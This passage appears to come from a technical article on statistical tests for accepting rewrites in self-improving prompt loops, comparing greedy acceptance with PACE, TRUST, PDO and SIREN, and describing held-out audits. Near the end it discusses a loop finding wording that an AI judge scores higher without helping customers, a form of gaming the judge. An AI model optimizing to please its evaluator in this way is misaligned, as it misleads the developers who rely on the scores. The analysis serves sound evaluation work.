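| 1.5B | PACE | 1.0 | 0% | 0% | +57 points |
| 3B | Greedy | 3.0 | 30% | 10% | +54 points |
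| 3B | PACE | 1.0 | 0% | 0% | +74 points |

The 20-point advantage at 3B is uncertain because greedy acceptance varied widely between seeds (a standard deviation of 30 points, against 4 for PACE). A paired test with a fixed number of items matched PACE on every measure in the table, so the benefit here came from using a test. Betting mainly reduced the work, since PACE could stop early and evaluated about 18% fewer problems than greedy acceptance. When ZayxShawn planted a milder fault, worth about 18 points, PACE recovered 14 points with no false acceptances. Greedy acceptance recovered all 18, but 17% of its acceptances were false.

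The second experiment produced no large improvement. The models answered at a temperature of 0.7, so their scores varied between runs. Each result is an average over three seeds.

| Model | Edits accepted per run, greedy | False, greedy | Change in accuracy, greedy | Edits accepted per run, PACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 20.7 | 82% | −4.9 points | 0.3 |
| 1.5B | 15.3 | 72% | −3.1 points | 0.3 |
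| 3B | 13.3 | 100% | 0.0 points | 0.0 |

Greedy acceptance kept changing the prompt without improving it, but it is less clear that the changes did harm. The 1.5B model's drop in score had a standard deviation of 7 points, and the 3B model's score did not drop even though none of its accepted edits helped. An audit of 120 problems can also mislabel a real gain of a point or two as false. The pattern recurred on a second arithmetic set and on multiple-choice science questions, where greedy acceptance kept 12 to 16 edits per run and PACE kept none.

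### Limits for one decision and for a whole run

The 5% limit in PACE applies to each candidate separately. If a loop tests 20 candidates and none is better than the incumbent, it will falsely accept up to one on average. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false acceptance could be as high as 64%. The proof also doesn't cover a loop that reuses its selection set to shape later candidates, which ZayxShawn treats as an empirical question.

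Other tests divide an error budget among the candidates. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) gives each successive candidate a smaller share, which limits the chance of even one false acceptance in a run of any length. Later candidates soon need strong evidence to be accepted. If the total were 5% and each share were half the one before, the tenth candidate would need 25 straight wins at a bet of 0.5.

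In *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, Gao, Qi and Cui (2026) set a looser goal, which is to limit the expected *proportion* of accepted edits that are unacceptably worse. Their test, TRUST, requires less wealth as the loop accepts more edits. With a budget of 10% split equally over 20 rounds, the first candidate has to reach a wealth of 200, but after three acceptances a candidate needs only 50. In practice, a language model gives larger shares to edits that look promising. The developer can also set a tolerated loss, so that the test screens out clearly worse candidates without requiring proof of improvement.

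TRUST also corrects for candidates that have adapted to reused items. Before drawing each item, it calculates the chance that the item appeared in an earlier round, and it makes the bet less favourable as that chance rises. The guarantee holds only if this correction is at least as large as the real bias, and the developer has to assume that it is. In tests with two models on question answering and programming, an average of 45.59% of the edits that greedy acceptance kept were no better than the incumbent, compared with 2.78% for TRUST. Gao and colleagues also report higher final scores with TRUST than with PACE-style tests.

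### What a noisy judge does to the bet

Suppose that a candidate truly wins 70% of the differing items and that a judge, unlike an exact-match grader, reverses each verdict at random with probability $f$. The share of recorded wins becomes

$$0.7\,(1-f) + 0.3\,f$$

When $f$ is 13.6%, Yagubyan's average flip rate, the recorded win rate is 64.6%. Dividing the logarithm of 20 by the average growth in log wealth per item gives the approximate number of differing pairs the test needs. The last column shows the same calculation for a smaller bet.

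| Random flips | Recorded win rate | Pairs needed, bet of 0.5 | Pairs needed, bet of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 70.0% | 39 | 39 |
| 5% | 68.0% | 56 | 47 |
| 13.6% | 64.6% | 186 | 70 |
| 20% | 62.0% | Wealth tends to shrink | 110 |

At the published bet of 0.5, judge noise raises the number of pairs needed almost fivefold, because the win rate falls close to the 63% at which wealth stops growing. Most of that increase comes from the size of the bet. A developer who expects a noisy judge can bet 0.3 and need about 70 pairs, though a rewrite that wins every comparison then needs 12 wins to be accepted instead of eight. The developer has to fix the bet in advance or base it only on earlier items.

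Ties can weaken the test further. PACE skips items on which the two versions do equally well, but a judge that must name a winner picks one at random. If 80% of the pairs are true ties and the candidate wins 70% of the others, it wins only 54% overall, which is too low for either bet. The judge should therefore be allowed to declare a tie.

Random flips in the judge's verdicts do not raise the chance of a false acceptance above 5%. If the candidate truly wins half of the differing items, random flips leave its win rate at 50%. If it wins fewer, they move the rate towards 50% but never past it. A judge biased towards the candidate can raise the chance above 5%. If the judge picks the new reply in 60% of equally good pairs, perhaps because the reply restates the problem, then with unlimited pairs and a bet of 0.5, a candidate that is no better than the original would pass a little under half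 the time. With a bet of 0.3 it would eventually pass every time, so the smaller bet, which copes better with noise, is more exposed to bias.

If the developer knows the size of the bias, the test can allow for it. A bet that is fair at a 60% win rate still halves the wealth after a loss, but multiplies it by 1.33 after a win instead of 1.5. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) makes a similar correction when testing a system's error rate, using the judge's estimated rates of correct and false alarms. To measure the bias when comparing two rules, the developer would need pairs of replies that people have rated as equally good, with the kinds of replies that the new rule produces.

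A betting test can also use pointwise scores. The developer divides each score difference by the largest possible one to get $d$, then multiplies the wealth by $1 + \lambda d$, where $\lambda$ is the bet. On the support example's scale from 1 to 10, a one-point gain raises the wealth by only 5.6% at a bet of 0.5. Detecting a true mean gain of 0.20 would then take about 360 conversations on average.

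### A search that expects noisy verdicts

*LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer* (Wu, Verma and colleagues, 2025) describes PDO, a loop designed around a judge that is expected to make mistakes. PDO keeps a pool of prompts and doesn't discard any after a single comparison. In the main experiments, it ran 30 rounds of 25 comparisons each, and at rounds 10 and 20 it replaced the ten weakest prompts with variations on the best three.

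PDO uses *Double Thompson Sampling* to choose which prompts to compare. For each pair of prompts, the wins and losses so far define a range of plausible win rates. PDO first finds the prompts that could still plausibly beat the most rivals. It then draws a random win rate from each range and picks the one that beats the most rivals in that draw. To choose an opponent, it considers only rivals that the chosen prompt hasn't clearly beaten, draws again, and takes the rival with the highest drawn win rate against the chosen prompt. The judge compares the two prompts' outputs, shown in random order, and PDO updates the win and loss counts. Most judge calls therefore go to strong prompts whose ranking is still uncertain. At the end, PDO selects the prompt that beats the most others more than half the time.

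SPO, the comparison method, is close to greedy acceptance. It runs the old and new prompts on three examples, collects three judge votes, and keeps the new prompt if it wins at least two. An equally good prompt therefore has an even chance of replacing the old one. PDO had the highest accuracy of the methods tested, including SPO, on 13 of 16 reasoning tasks with Llama 3.3 70B as the judge and no answer key.

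It did worse than SPO on a geometry task, scoring 59.8% against 65.0%. Wu and colleagues traced this to the judge by measuring how often the judge picked the correct answer when two prompts produced different answers.

| Judge | Geometry | Tracking seven objects | Working out who is lying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 59% | 89% | 85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87% | 98% | 99% |

With a perfect judge, PDO found the best of 20 prompts by the fourth round. With Llama as the judge, the prompt PDO ranked first on the geometry task was actually only about the sixth to eighth best, and further comparisons did not improve the choice. Replacing Llama with Claude raised PDO above SPO on that task at every budget tested. Judge accuracy matters as much to a betting test such as PACE. If a candidate's true win rate is 70%, a judge that is 59% accurate would report a win rate of about 54%, and PACE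 would almost never accept the candidate.

The judge was less reliable when both prompts gave the same answer and it had to compare their reasoning. Wu and colleagues tried recording such verdicts as 0.7 of a win for one prompt and 0.3 for the other, which often made the search steadier. But PDO only ranks the prompts in its pool and puts no limit on the chance that the winner is worse than the rule already in use. A developer who uses PDO to find a candidate still needs an acceptance rule to decide whether to adopt it.

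### When a missed improvement costs more

The right acceptance rule depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. In the support example, with the assumed prior, the measured gain of 0.20 implied an expected true gain of only 0.02 and a 56% chance that the new rule is better. A developer who weighs gains and losses equally should accept it, but one who weighs losses more than about one and a half times as heavily as equal gains should reject it.

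Missing an improvement does more harm than accepting a rewrite that doesn't help when the starting rule is crude and most rewrites improve it, or when true gains are small and the loop needs many of them. ZayxShawn advises against PACE's default settings in these cases and suggests a higher $\alpha$ or more test items. A lenient acceptance rule is also easier to justify if the developer can undo a rewrite immediately and will check the result on other items before release.

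A false acceptance does more harm when the incumbent already works well, when users depend on cases it handles correctly, or when nobody will review the change. For example, a rewrite that weakens a clause stopping the support assistant from promising refunds could do more harm than many small improvements in tone do good, and the average score over 30 ordinary conversations might not reflect the damage. To protect such a clause, the developer can reject any candidate that fails a refund case the incumbent handles, whatever its average gain.

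## Checking the gain of a whole run on unused items

A loop that runs for 20 rounds makes 20 accept-or-reject decisions, usually on the same selection set. The difference between the first and last scores in its log usually overstates the total improvement, because some of the accepted rules scored well on those items partly by luck. The developer can get a better estimate by scoring the starting rule and the final rule on items not used in the run.

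### The luckiest of several candidates

When a loop writes four candidates and picks the one with the highest score, the winner is usually somewhat better and luckier than the others. Its measured gain is therefore too high on average, an effect called the *winner's curse*. A single candidate chosen before scoring would not have this bias.

Hu and Tang derive the size of the effect. As before, $s$ is the standard deviation of the candidates' true effects. The error in a measured gain again has two parts: $u$, which comes from the incumbent's score and is the same for all candidates in the round, and the candidate's own error, with a standard deviation of $e_\eta$. The measured gains within a round then have a standard deviation of $\sigma_w = \sqrt{s^2 + e_\eta^2}$, and the winner's measured gain $\hat{\Delta}$ exceeds its true gain $\Delta$ on average by

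$$\mathbb{E}[\hat{\Delta} - \Delta] = \frac{e_\eta^2}{s^2 + e_\eta^2}\;\sigma_w\,\kappa_K + \mathbb{E}[u]$$

Here $\kappa_K$ is the average of the highest of $K$ draws from a standard normal distribution, about 1.03 for four candidates and 1.77 for 16. The overstatement is the share of the variance due to error, times the spread of the measured gains, times the winner's typical lead in standard deviations. The last term is zero if every round uses new items.

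In the support example, the standard error of a gain over 30 conversations was 0.24. If half of that variance comes from the candidate, $e_\eta$ is 0.17. With $s$ at 0.20, as assumed earlier, $\sigma_w$ is 0.26 and error accounts for 42% of the variance. The winner of four candidates therefore looks 0.42 × 0.26 × 1.03 = 0.11 points better than it is. With 16 candidates the overstatement is 0.19, and with four candidates and 266 conversations it is less than 0.02.

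The formula averages over all winners, including those the loop then rejects. Among accepted candidates, measured gains can be too high by more than the formula gives, especially when most rewrites do harm. A single candidate that is truly 0.24 points worse than the incumbent passes greedy acceptance 16% of the time. When it passes, its measured gain is too high by 0.37 points on average, so a loss of 0.24 appears in the log as a gain of about 0.13.

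Hu and Tang checked the formula on runs in which they scored every candidate on 600 further items. They picked each round's winner on a small subset, then measured its lead over the round's average on the remaining items. With 16 items in the subset, the lead on the remaining items was 1 to 51% of the lead on the subset, depending on the model and task. Across nine settings and several subset sizes, the formula predicted this ratio with an average error of 0.064.

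### A lucky incumbent sets the bar

If the loop accepts a candidate that scored well by luck and reuses the selection set, the incumbent's stored score stays too high. A rule's *inflation* is its score on the selection set minus its score on held-out items. The table gives the average inflation in Hu and Tang's main experiment with greedy acceptance, in percentage points relative to the starting instruction's inflation.

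| Items in the selection set | Rounds 1–3 | Rounds 4–10 | Rounds 11–20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7.6 | 11.8 | 13.6 |
| 64 | 3.6 | 5.9 | 7.2 |
| 256 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 1.7 |

An incumbent's inflated score, like a lucky cached score, is harder for later candidates to beat unless they benefit from the same luck. Hu and Tang call this *lock-in*. It makes greedy acceptance stricter than it looks, which may keep out harmful rewrites but also block real improvements.

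The evidence for lock-in is indirect. With 16 items, the measured gains of candidates that replaced an already selected incumbent were too high by 5.2 points on average, compared with 9.7 points under the model for a fresh selection set. In the runs that scored every candidate on held-out items, the share of candidates with a positive measured gain fell from 61% in the first round to 1.7% in rounds 11 to 20, while the share with a positive held-out gain fell only from 50% to 16%. But most of the late held-out gains were smaller than 1.8 points, too small to distinguish from zero on 600 items, so it isn't clear how much improvement the loop missed.

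Drawing a new selection set every round prevents a lucky score from carrying over, but it did not help in the one setting where Hu and Tang tried it. Over three runs on TREC, the loop accepted 33 rewrites with fresh sets and 16 with a reused set. The average real gain was 14.4 points with fresh sets and 21.3 with the reused set. This is weak evidence against fresh sets, because those runs also happened to produce fewer valid candidates per round. The result is consistent with the idea that an inflated score for the incumbent gives some protection when most rewrites do harm.

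### Reported and real gains over 20 rounds

In the preregistered main experiment, Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters rewrote their own one-sentence instructions for 20 rounds, with four candidates per round and eight runs per condition. The tasks were TREC, GSM8K and Banking77, in which the model sorts bank customers' messages into 77 categories. The failure examples shown to the rewriting model came from a separate pool, so the size of the selection set affected only the scoring. The table gives the results of greedy acceptance in percentage points, with real gains measured on 600 held-out items.

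| Task and model | Real gain, 16 items | Real gain, 256 items | Final inflation, 16 items | Final inflation, 256 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC, 1.5B | 13.7 | 24.2 | 17.3 | 1.4 |
| TREC, 7B | 14.0 | 20.4 | 16.6 | 1.3 |
| Banking77, 1.5B | −0.6 | −0.5 | 13.2 | 2.7 |
| GSM8K, 1.5B | 1.5 | 3.1 | 19.6 | 4.9 |

Inflation fell from 13–20 points with 16 items to 1–5 points with 256. The drop was statistically significant in every setting except Banking77 ($p$ = 0.058). On Banking77 with 16 items, the loop's own score rose by 12.5 points, but accuracy on held-out items did not improve.

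Larger selection sets led to better instructions on TREC but not detectably better ones on GSM8K, where no version of the loop gained more than 3.1 points. A larger set can only help the loop choose among the candidates it has. After the first round, only 4 to 39% of candidates beat the incumbent, and the average rewrite lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 13.5 points, depending on the setting. Having a 14-billion-parameter model write candidates for the smallest model did not much raise the share that beat the incumbent, though the final gains on TREC were larger.

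Most developers start with a better instruction than a single sentence, so Hu and Tang restarted the loop with a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, from an instruction that an earlier run had produced. With 16 items, the loop reported gains of 14.8 points on TREC and 11.7 on Banking77, while the real changes were −1.5 and +0.2. With 256 items, the reported gains were 6.0 and 3.6, and the real gains were 4.6 and 2.0. These figures are averages over eight runs. Hu and Tang added four of the runs after seeing the first four, so they treat the combined significance tests as exploratory.

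### Stricter acceptance rules over whole runs

Every stricter rule that Hu and Tang tested did better than greedy acceptance in isolated decisions on 16 items. That advantage disappeared over whole runs that reused one set of 16 items. The table gives real gains in percentage points.

| Task and model | Greedy | McNemar's test at 5% | Select, then confirm | Threshold from prior knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
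| TREC, 1.5B | 13.7 | 6.3 | 15.8 | 12.4 |
| TREC, 7B | 14.0 | 1.8 | 7.6 | 11.5 |
| Banking77, 1.5B | −0.6 | 0.0 | −2.3 | 0.5 |
| GSM8K, 1.5B | 1.5 | 0.0 | 1.1 | −4.3 |

Averaged over the four settings, the prior-based threshold ended 2.1 points below greedy acceptance (standard error 1.1), and select-then-confirm ended 1.6 points below (standard error 1.2). Neither difference is statistically significant, but the confidence interval for the prior-based threshold barely includes any advantage over greedy acceptance. The prior-based threshold did worst on GSM8K, where the prior came from a single pilot run.

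McNemar's test accepted only three rewrites in 32 runs. None was harmful, but the test missed most of the improvement available on TREC. With 64 items on GSM8K, runs using the test gained an average of 2.7 points while those using greedy acceptance lost 1.1, so a stricter test does not always reduce accuracy. That comparison was not one of the planned tests, and both averages have standard errors above one point.

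The isolated decisions each used a fresh selection set, so they had no lock-in. They also showed only the immediate effect of a decision, whereas in a whole run each accepted rewrite changes which candidates come next. An acceptance rule that looks good on single decisions therefore still needs testing in complete runs.

### The scores that GEPA and MIPROv2 select on

Hu and Tang found the same overstatement in two widely used prompt optimizers. GEPA has a model reflect on failures and rewrite the instruction, then returns the version that scores best on a validation set, its selection set. MIPROv2 writes a fixed pool of instructions, then searches among them. For both, Qwen3.5-4B did the tasks and the larger Qwen3.8-27B wrote the instructions. The gains are averages over five runs, in percentage points.

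| Optimizer and task | Reported, 16 items | Real, 16 items | Reported, 256 items | Real, 256 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, TREC | 38.8 | 19.2 | 15.9 | 18.9 |
| GEPA, Banking77 | 18.8 | 1.2 | 2.9 | 1.2 |
| GEPA, GSM8K | 6.2 | −0.9 | 1.0 | −0.4 |
| MIPROv2, TREC | 11.2 | 5.8 | 12.1 | 11.4 |
| MIPROv2, Banking77 | 5.0 | −1.6 | 2.5 | 0.1 |

With 16 items, the gain in GEPA's validation score was about twice the real gain on TREC and more than 15 times the real gain on Banking77. These results concern the score a user sees while the optimizer runs. They don't cast doubt on the GEPA paper's published gains, because the paper reports accuracy on separate test sets.

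GEPA's real gains did not depend on the size of the validation set, but MIPROv2's gain on TREC roughly doubled with the larger set. The GEPA runs had a fixed budget of 1,000 scored answers, so a smaller set left more of the budget for writing new versions. MIPROv2 had almost the same pool of instructions with either set, so the larger set only made the selection among them more accurate.

More search also gives candidates more chances to score well by luck. When Hu and Tang extended GEPA's budget to 2,250 answers, the 16-item runs on TREC showed a gain of 45.0 points, but the real gain was 18.5. The formula predicted an overstatement of 14.1 points, and the actual overstatement was 26.5. The formula assumes one round of independent candidates, whereas GEPA builds new versions from earlier ones that it selected on the same items.

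### Why PACE looked better in its own tests

In ZayxShawn's tests, PACE's series of bets rejected nearly all the unhelpful edits that greedy acceptance let in. Part of the disagreement with Hu and Tang comes from measuring different outcomes. PACE's clearest advantage was in the number of false acceptances, but Hu and Tang compared final accuracy, where PACE's advantage was small in most tests. For example, on SVAMP, the second arithmetic set, PACE gained 43 points and greedy acceptance gained 41 with the 1.5B model, while both gained 45 with the 3B model.

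The available improvements also differed in size. Removing ZayxShawn's planted fault raised accuracy so much that PACE detected the improvement with only 20 selection items. In Hu and Tang's TREC runs, the first round delivered only 38 to 54% of the Qwen2.5 models' final gain. The rest came in later steps, many of which a strict test on 16 items would probably miss.

Hu and Tang tested PACE only on isolated decisions. In exploratory whole runs, they instead tried a related betting test that adjusts the size of its bets. It accepted nothing with 16 items. With 64 items on TREC, it ended 1.8 points below greedy acceptance for the 1.5B model and 9.5 points below for the 7B model, with three runs per model.

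Hu and Tang's loop also tested the best of four candidates per round, while ZayxShawn's tested a single edit, and choosing the best of four raises the rate of false acceptances. This favours PACE's setup for controlling false acceptances, but it doesn't explain why strict tests missed so many real gains on TREC.

Reusing stored answers may also explain why greedy acceptance kept 13 to 21 edits per run in ZayxShawn's experiment without a planted fault, but only about two per run in Hu and Tang's main experiment with 16 items. Both loops reused their selection items, but Hu and Tang also stored each instruction's answers, so an incumbent that scored high by luck kept that score. ZayxShawn's models answered at a temperature of 0.7. If that loop sampled new answers from the incumbent for each comparison, as PACE's algorithm does, the incumbent would have lost part of its lucky gain by the next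 round, and later edits would have had a lower score to beat. Neither study tested this explanation.

### What carries over to a loop with a judge

Both studies graded answers with fixed rules, so neither measured how a judge affects a whole run. The winner's curse still applies with a judge, because the formula works for any source of random error. In the support example, a noiseless judge would lower the winner's overstatement from 0.11 to about 0.07 points. The remaining 0.07 points come from the choice of conversations and the randomness of the replies.

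The size of the inflation after 20 rounds is harder to predict. Rescoring the incumbent's saved replies each round keeps judge noise from carrying over, but luck in the replies and in the choice of conversations still affects the scores. It is also only an inference that stricter acceptance rules would lose as much in a judge-scored loop as they did on TREC.

A whole run also gives the judge's bias more chances to affect the result. Over 20 rounds of four candidates, the loop tries 80 rewrites and may find wording that the judge scores higher but that doesn't help customers. Such a gain will probably not shrink on unused items if the same judge scores them. Elganayni and colleagues tested on 2,541 unused law questions, but with the same judge that had guided the rewriting. Their test therefore ruled out luck as the main explanation for the gain, but it did not rule out the judge's bias.

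### Auditing the start and the end of a run

Hu and Tang recommend an audit that requires no change to the loop. They scored the starting instruction and the incumbent after 19 rounds on items that the loop had never used for selection. For 151 runs with 16 selection items, they compared several estimates of the total gain with the real gain, measured on a separate set of 300 items. The real gain averaged 6.2 points.

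| Estimate of the gain | Extra answers to score | Average error | Root-mean-square error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The loop's own score | 0 | +10.8 points | 15.5 points |
| The loop's own score, reduced for luck | 0 | +0.7 | 10.7 |
| Audit with 16 unused items | 32 | 0.0 | 10.7 |
| Audit with 64 unused items | 128 | 0.0 | 5.7 |
| Audit with 128 unused items | 256 | −0.1 | 4.4 |

The root-mean-square error in the last column shows how far off a single estimate typically is. With 64 items, the audit removed the average bias, but a single estimate was still typically off by about 6 points, nearly as much as the average gain. Some of that error comes from the 300-item comparison set. With that part removed, the table implies that a standard error of 2 points would take roughly 400 audit items. The 64-item audit took 128 extra answers, a tenth of the number these loops used to score candidates.

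The method in the second row uses the loop's own log to estimate how much of each accepted gain was luck. The estimate is accurate on average across all the runs, but its error in individual settings ranged from −8.5 to +5.8 points. The method can't detect the error that all candidates share on a reused selection set.

For a judge-scored loop, the procedure needs a few additions.

1. Before the first round, the developer sets aside a random sample of conversations and keeps it away from both the selection step and the model that writes the candidates. Duplicates need a check by text. Hu and Tang separated items by ID and later found 12 TREC questions whose exact wording appeared on both sides, though removing them didn't change the conclusions.
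2. After the last round, the assistant writes new replies to these conversations under the starting rule and the final rule.
3. The judge scores both sets with the same frozen prompt, several times if replies are expensive.
4. A second judge, which played no part in the run, scores the same replies.
5. The developer calculates the gain for each conversation and reports the average with its standard error, separately for each judge.

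In the support example, the standard error of the gain on 64 unused conversations would be 0.16 with one call per reply and 0.13 with five. With 300 conversations and one call per reply, it would be 0.08. The starting and final rules may differ more than two neighbouring versions do, which would make these errors larger.

Suppose the total gain is 0.60 points in the loop, 0.35 when the same judge scores the unused conversations, and 0.05 when the second judge scores them. If the standard errors are small, the drop from 0.60 to 0.35 comes from luck that built up during the run. The gap between 0.35 and 0.05 comes from the judges scoring the new replies differently. Either judge could be wrong, and both could share a bias, so people need to rate some of the replies before the developer can call the change an improvement.

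The audit set counts as unused only until someone acts on its result. If the final rule fails and the developer tests earlier versions on it until one passes, the audit set has become another selection set.

### SIREN and the score of a repeated search

A simple audit estimates the gain of one final rule. In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) instead ask how well the whole search procedure would perform. Their method, SIREN, runs after the search has ended, using a frozen shortlist of prompts and a pool of items that the search didn't use.

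SIREN splits the pool of items into two halves. It scores a frozen shortlist of prompts on the first half, gives higher-scoring prompts more weight, and calculates the weighted average of the prompts' scores on the second half. It repeats this with ten different splits and averages the results. It then resamples the items to get a confidence interval without repeating the search. The interval accounts for uncertainty from choosing among the shortlisted prompts, but not for the possibility that another search would have produced different prompts.

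The main test used maths and law questions from the multiple-choice exam MMLU-Pro, with eleven open-weight models, two search methods and four budgets, for a total of 176 combinations. Reporting the best prompt's score gave results that averaged 1.0 to 3.1 points above a common reference, depending on the subject and search method. SIREN's averages were within 0.2 points of that reference.

Most of that difference probably isn't due to luck. The reference value is for SIREN's weighted mixture of prompts, and the weights are almost equal. A prompt that scores 0.40 gets only 1.1 times the weight of one that scores 0.30, so the best prompt should beat this near-average of the shortlist even when its score isn't overestimated. When Zhang and colleagues compared each method with the quantity it was meant to estimate, the average errors were almost the same, at 0.22 points for the best prompt's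 score and 0.24 for SIREN. Each method was also right in 165 of 176 cases about whether the search had beaten the default prompt.

SIREN is therefore useful for comparing search procedures with proper error bars, but a developer who will deploy a particular rule learns more from auditing that rule.

### Comparing a run with one in which nothing changed

An audit is easier to interpret if the developer knows what result it would give if the model had not really changed. Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Phantom Gains* for a model that trains on its own answers. They trained Qwen3-8B for three rounds and evaluated an untrained copy in the same way.

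Xu and colleagues evaluated the untrained copy twice on 200 maths problems, and it appeared to change. With one answer per problem at temperature 0, it failed nine problems in the second evaluation that it had solved in the first, and solved six that it had failed. With 128 answers per problem, one problem appeared lost and none gained. Much of the variation came from batching. In a separate test, 16 of 200 verdicts changed between runs with many requests in progress at once, and four changed when requests were sent one at a time.

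A common measure of new ability, which counts problems that the model never solved before training but solved at least once afterwards, also showed false gains. The untrained copy had failed all 128 attempts at each of 25 competition problems. In another 128 attempts at each, it solved seven of them once, an apparent gain of 28%. Requiring two correct answers reduced that gain to zero, but the stricter measure still averaged 5.8% across 110 comparisons between evaluations of the untrained model. Four baseline evaluations were too few to estimate this rate well, and it took nine to get within two percentage points of the figure from all eleven.

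Xu and colleagues then pooled the eleven baseline evaluations and tested each problem separately, correcting for the number of tests. This method found no false improvements when they held out each baseline in turn. When trained on a stronger model's answers, Qwen3-8B improved on 33 to 37 of 60 competition problems per run. When trained on its own majority answers, it improved on 19 problems in one run and four in each of two others, and its average accuracy changed by +3.3, −1.5 and +0.7 points. One successful run is therefore weak evidence that a self-improvement method works.

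An average can also hide losses. On 1,163 problems chosen to be near the limit of the model's ability, another self-training method raised average accuracy by 5.6 points, but the model failed 106 problems it had solved before. The untrained copy failed about eight such problems. An audit of a rewritten rule should list the conversations that got worse, since one of them may be the refund case the developer wanted to protect.

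Xu and colleagues trained a model's weights, but the same control works for a loop that rewrites rules. The developer replaces every candidate with an exact copy of the starting rule, turns caching off and runs the loop as usual. Any rise in the score is then noise. In the support example, suppose the loop makes four copies per round for 20 rounds, gets new replies for each copy and keeps the highest score. If variation between replies makes up 60% of $s_d^2$, as assumed earlier, the log would show a false gain of about 0.36 points.
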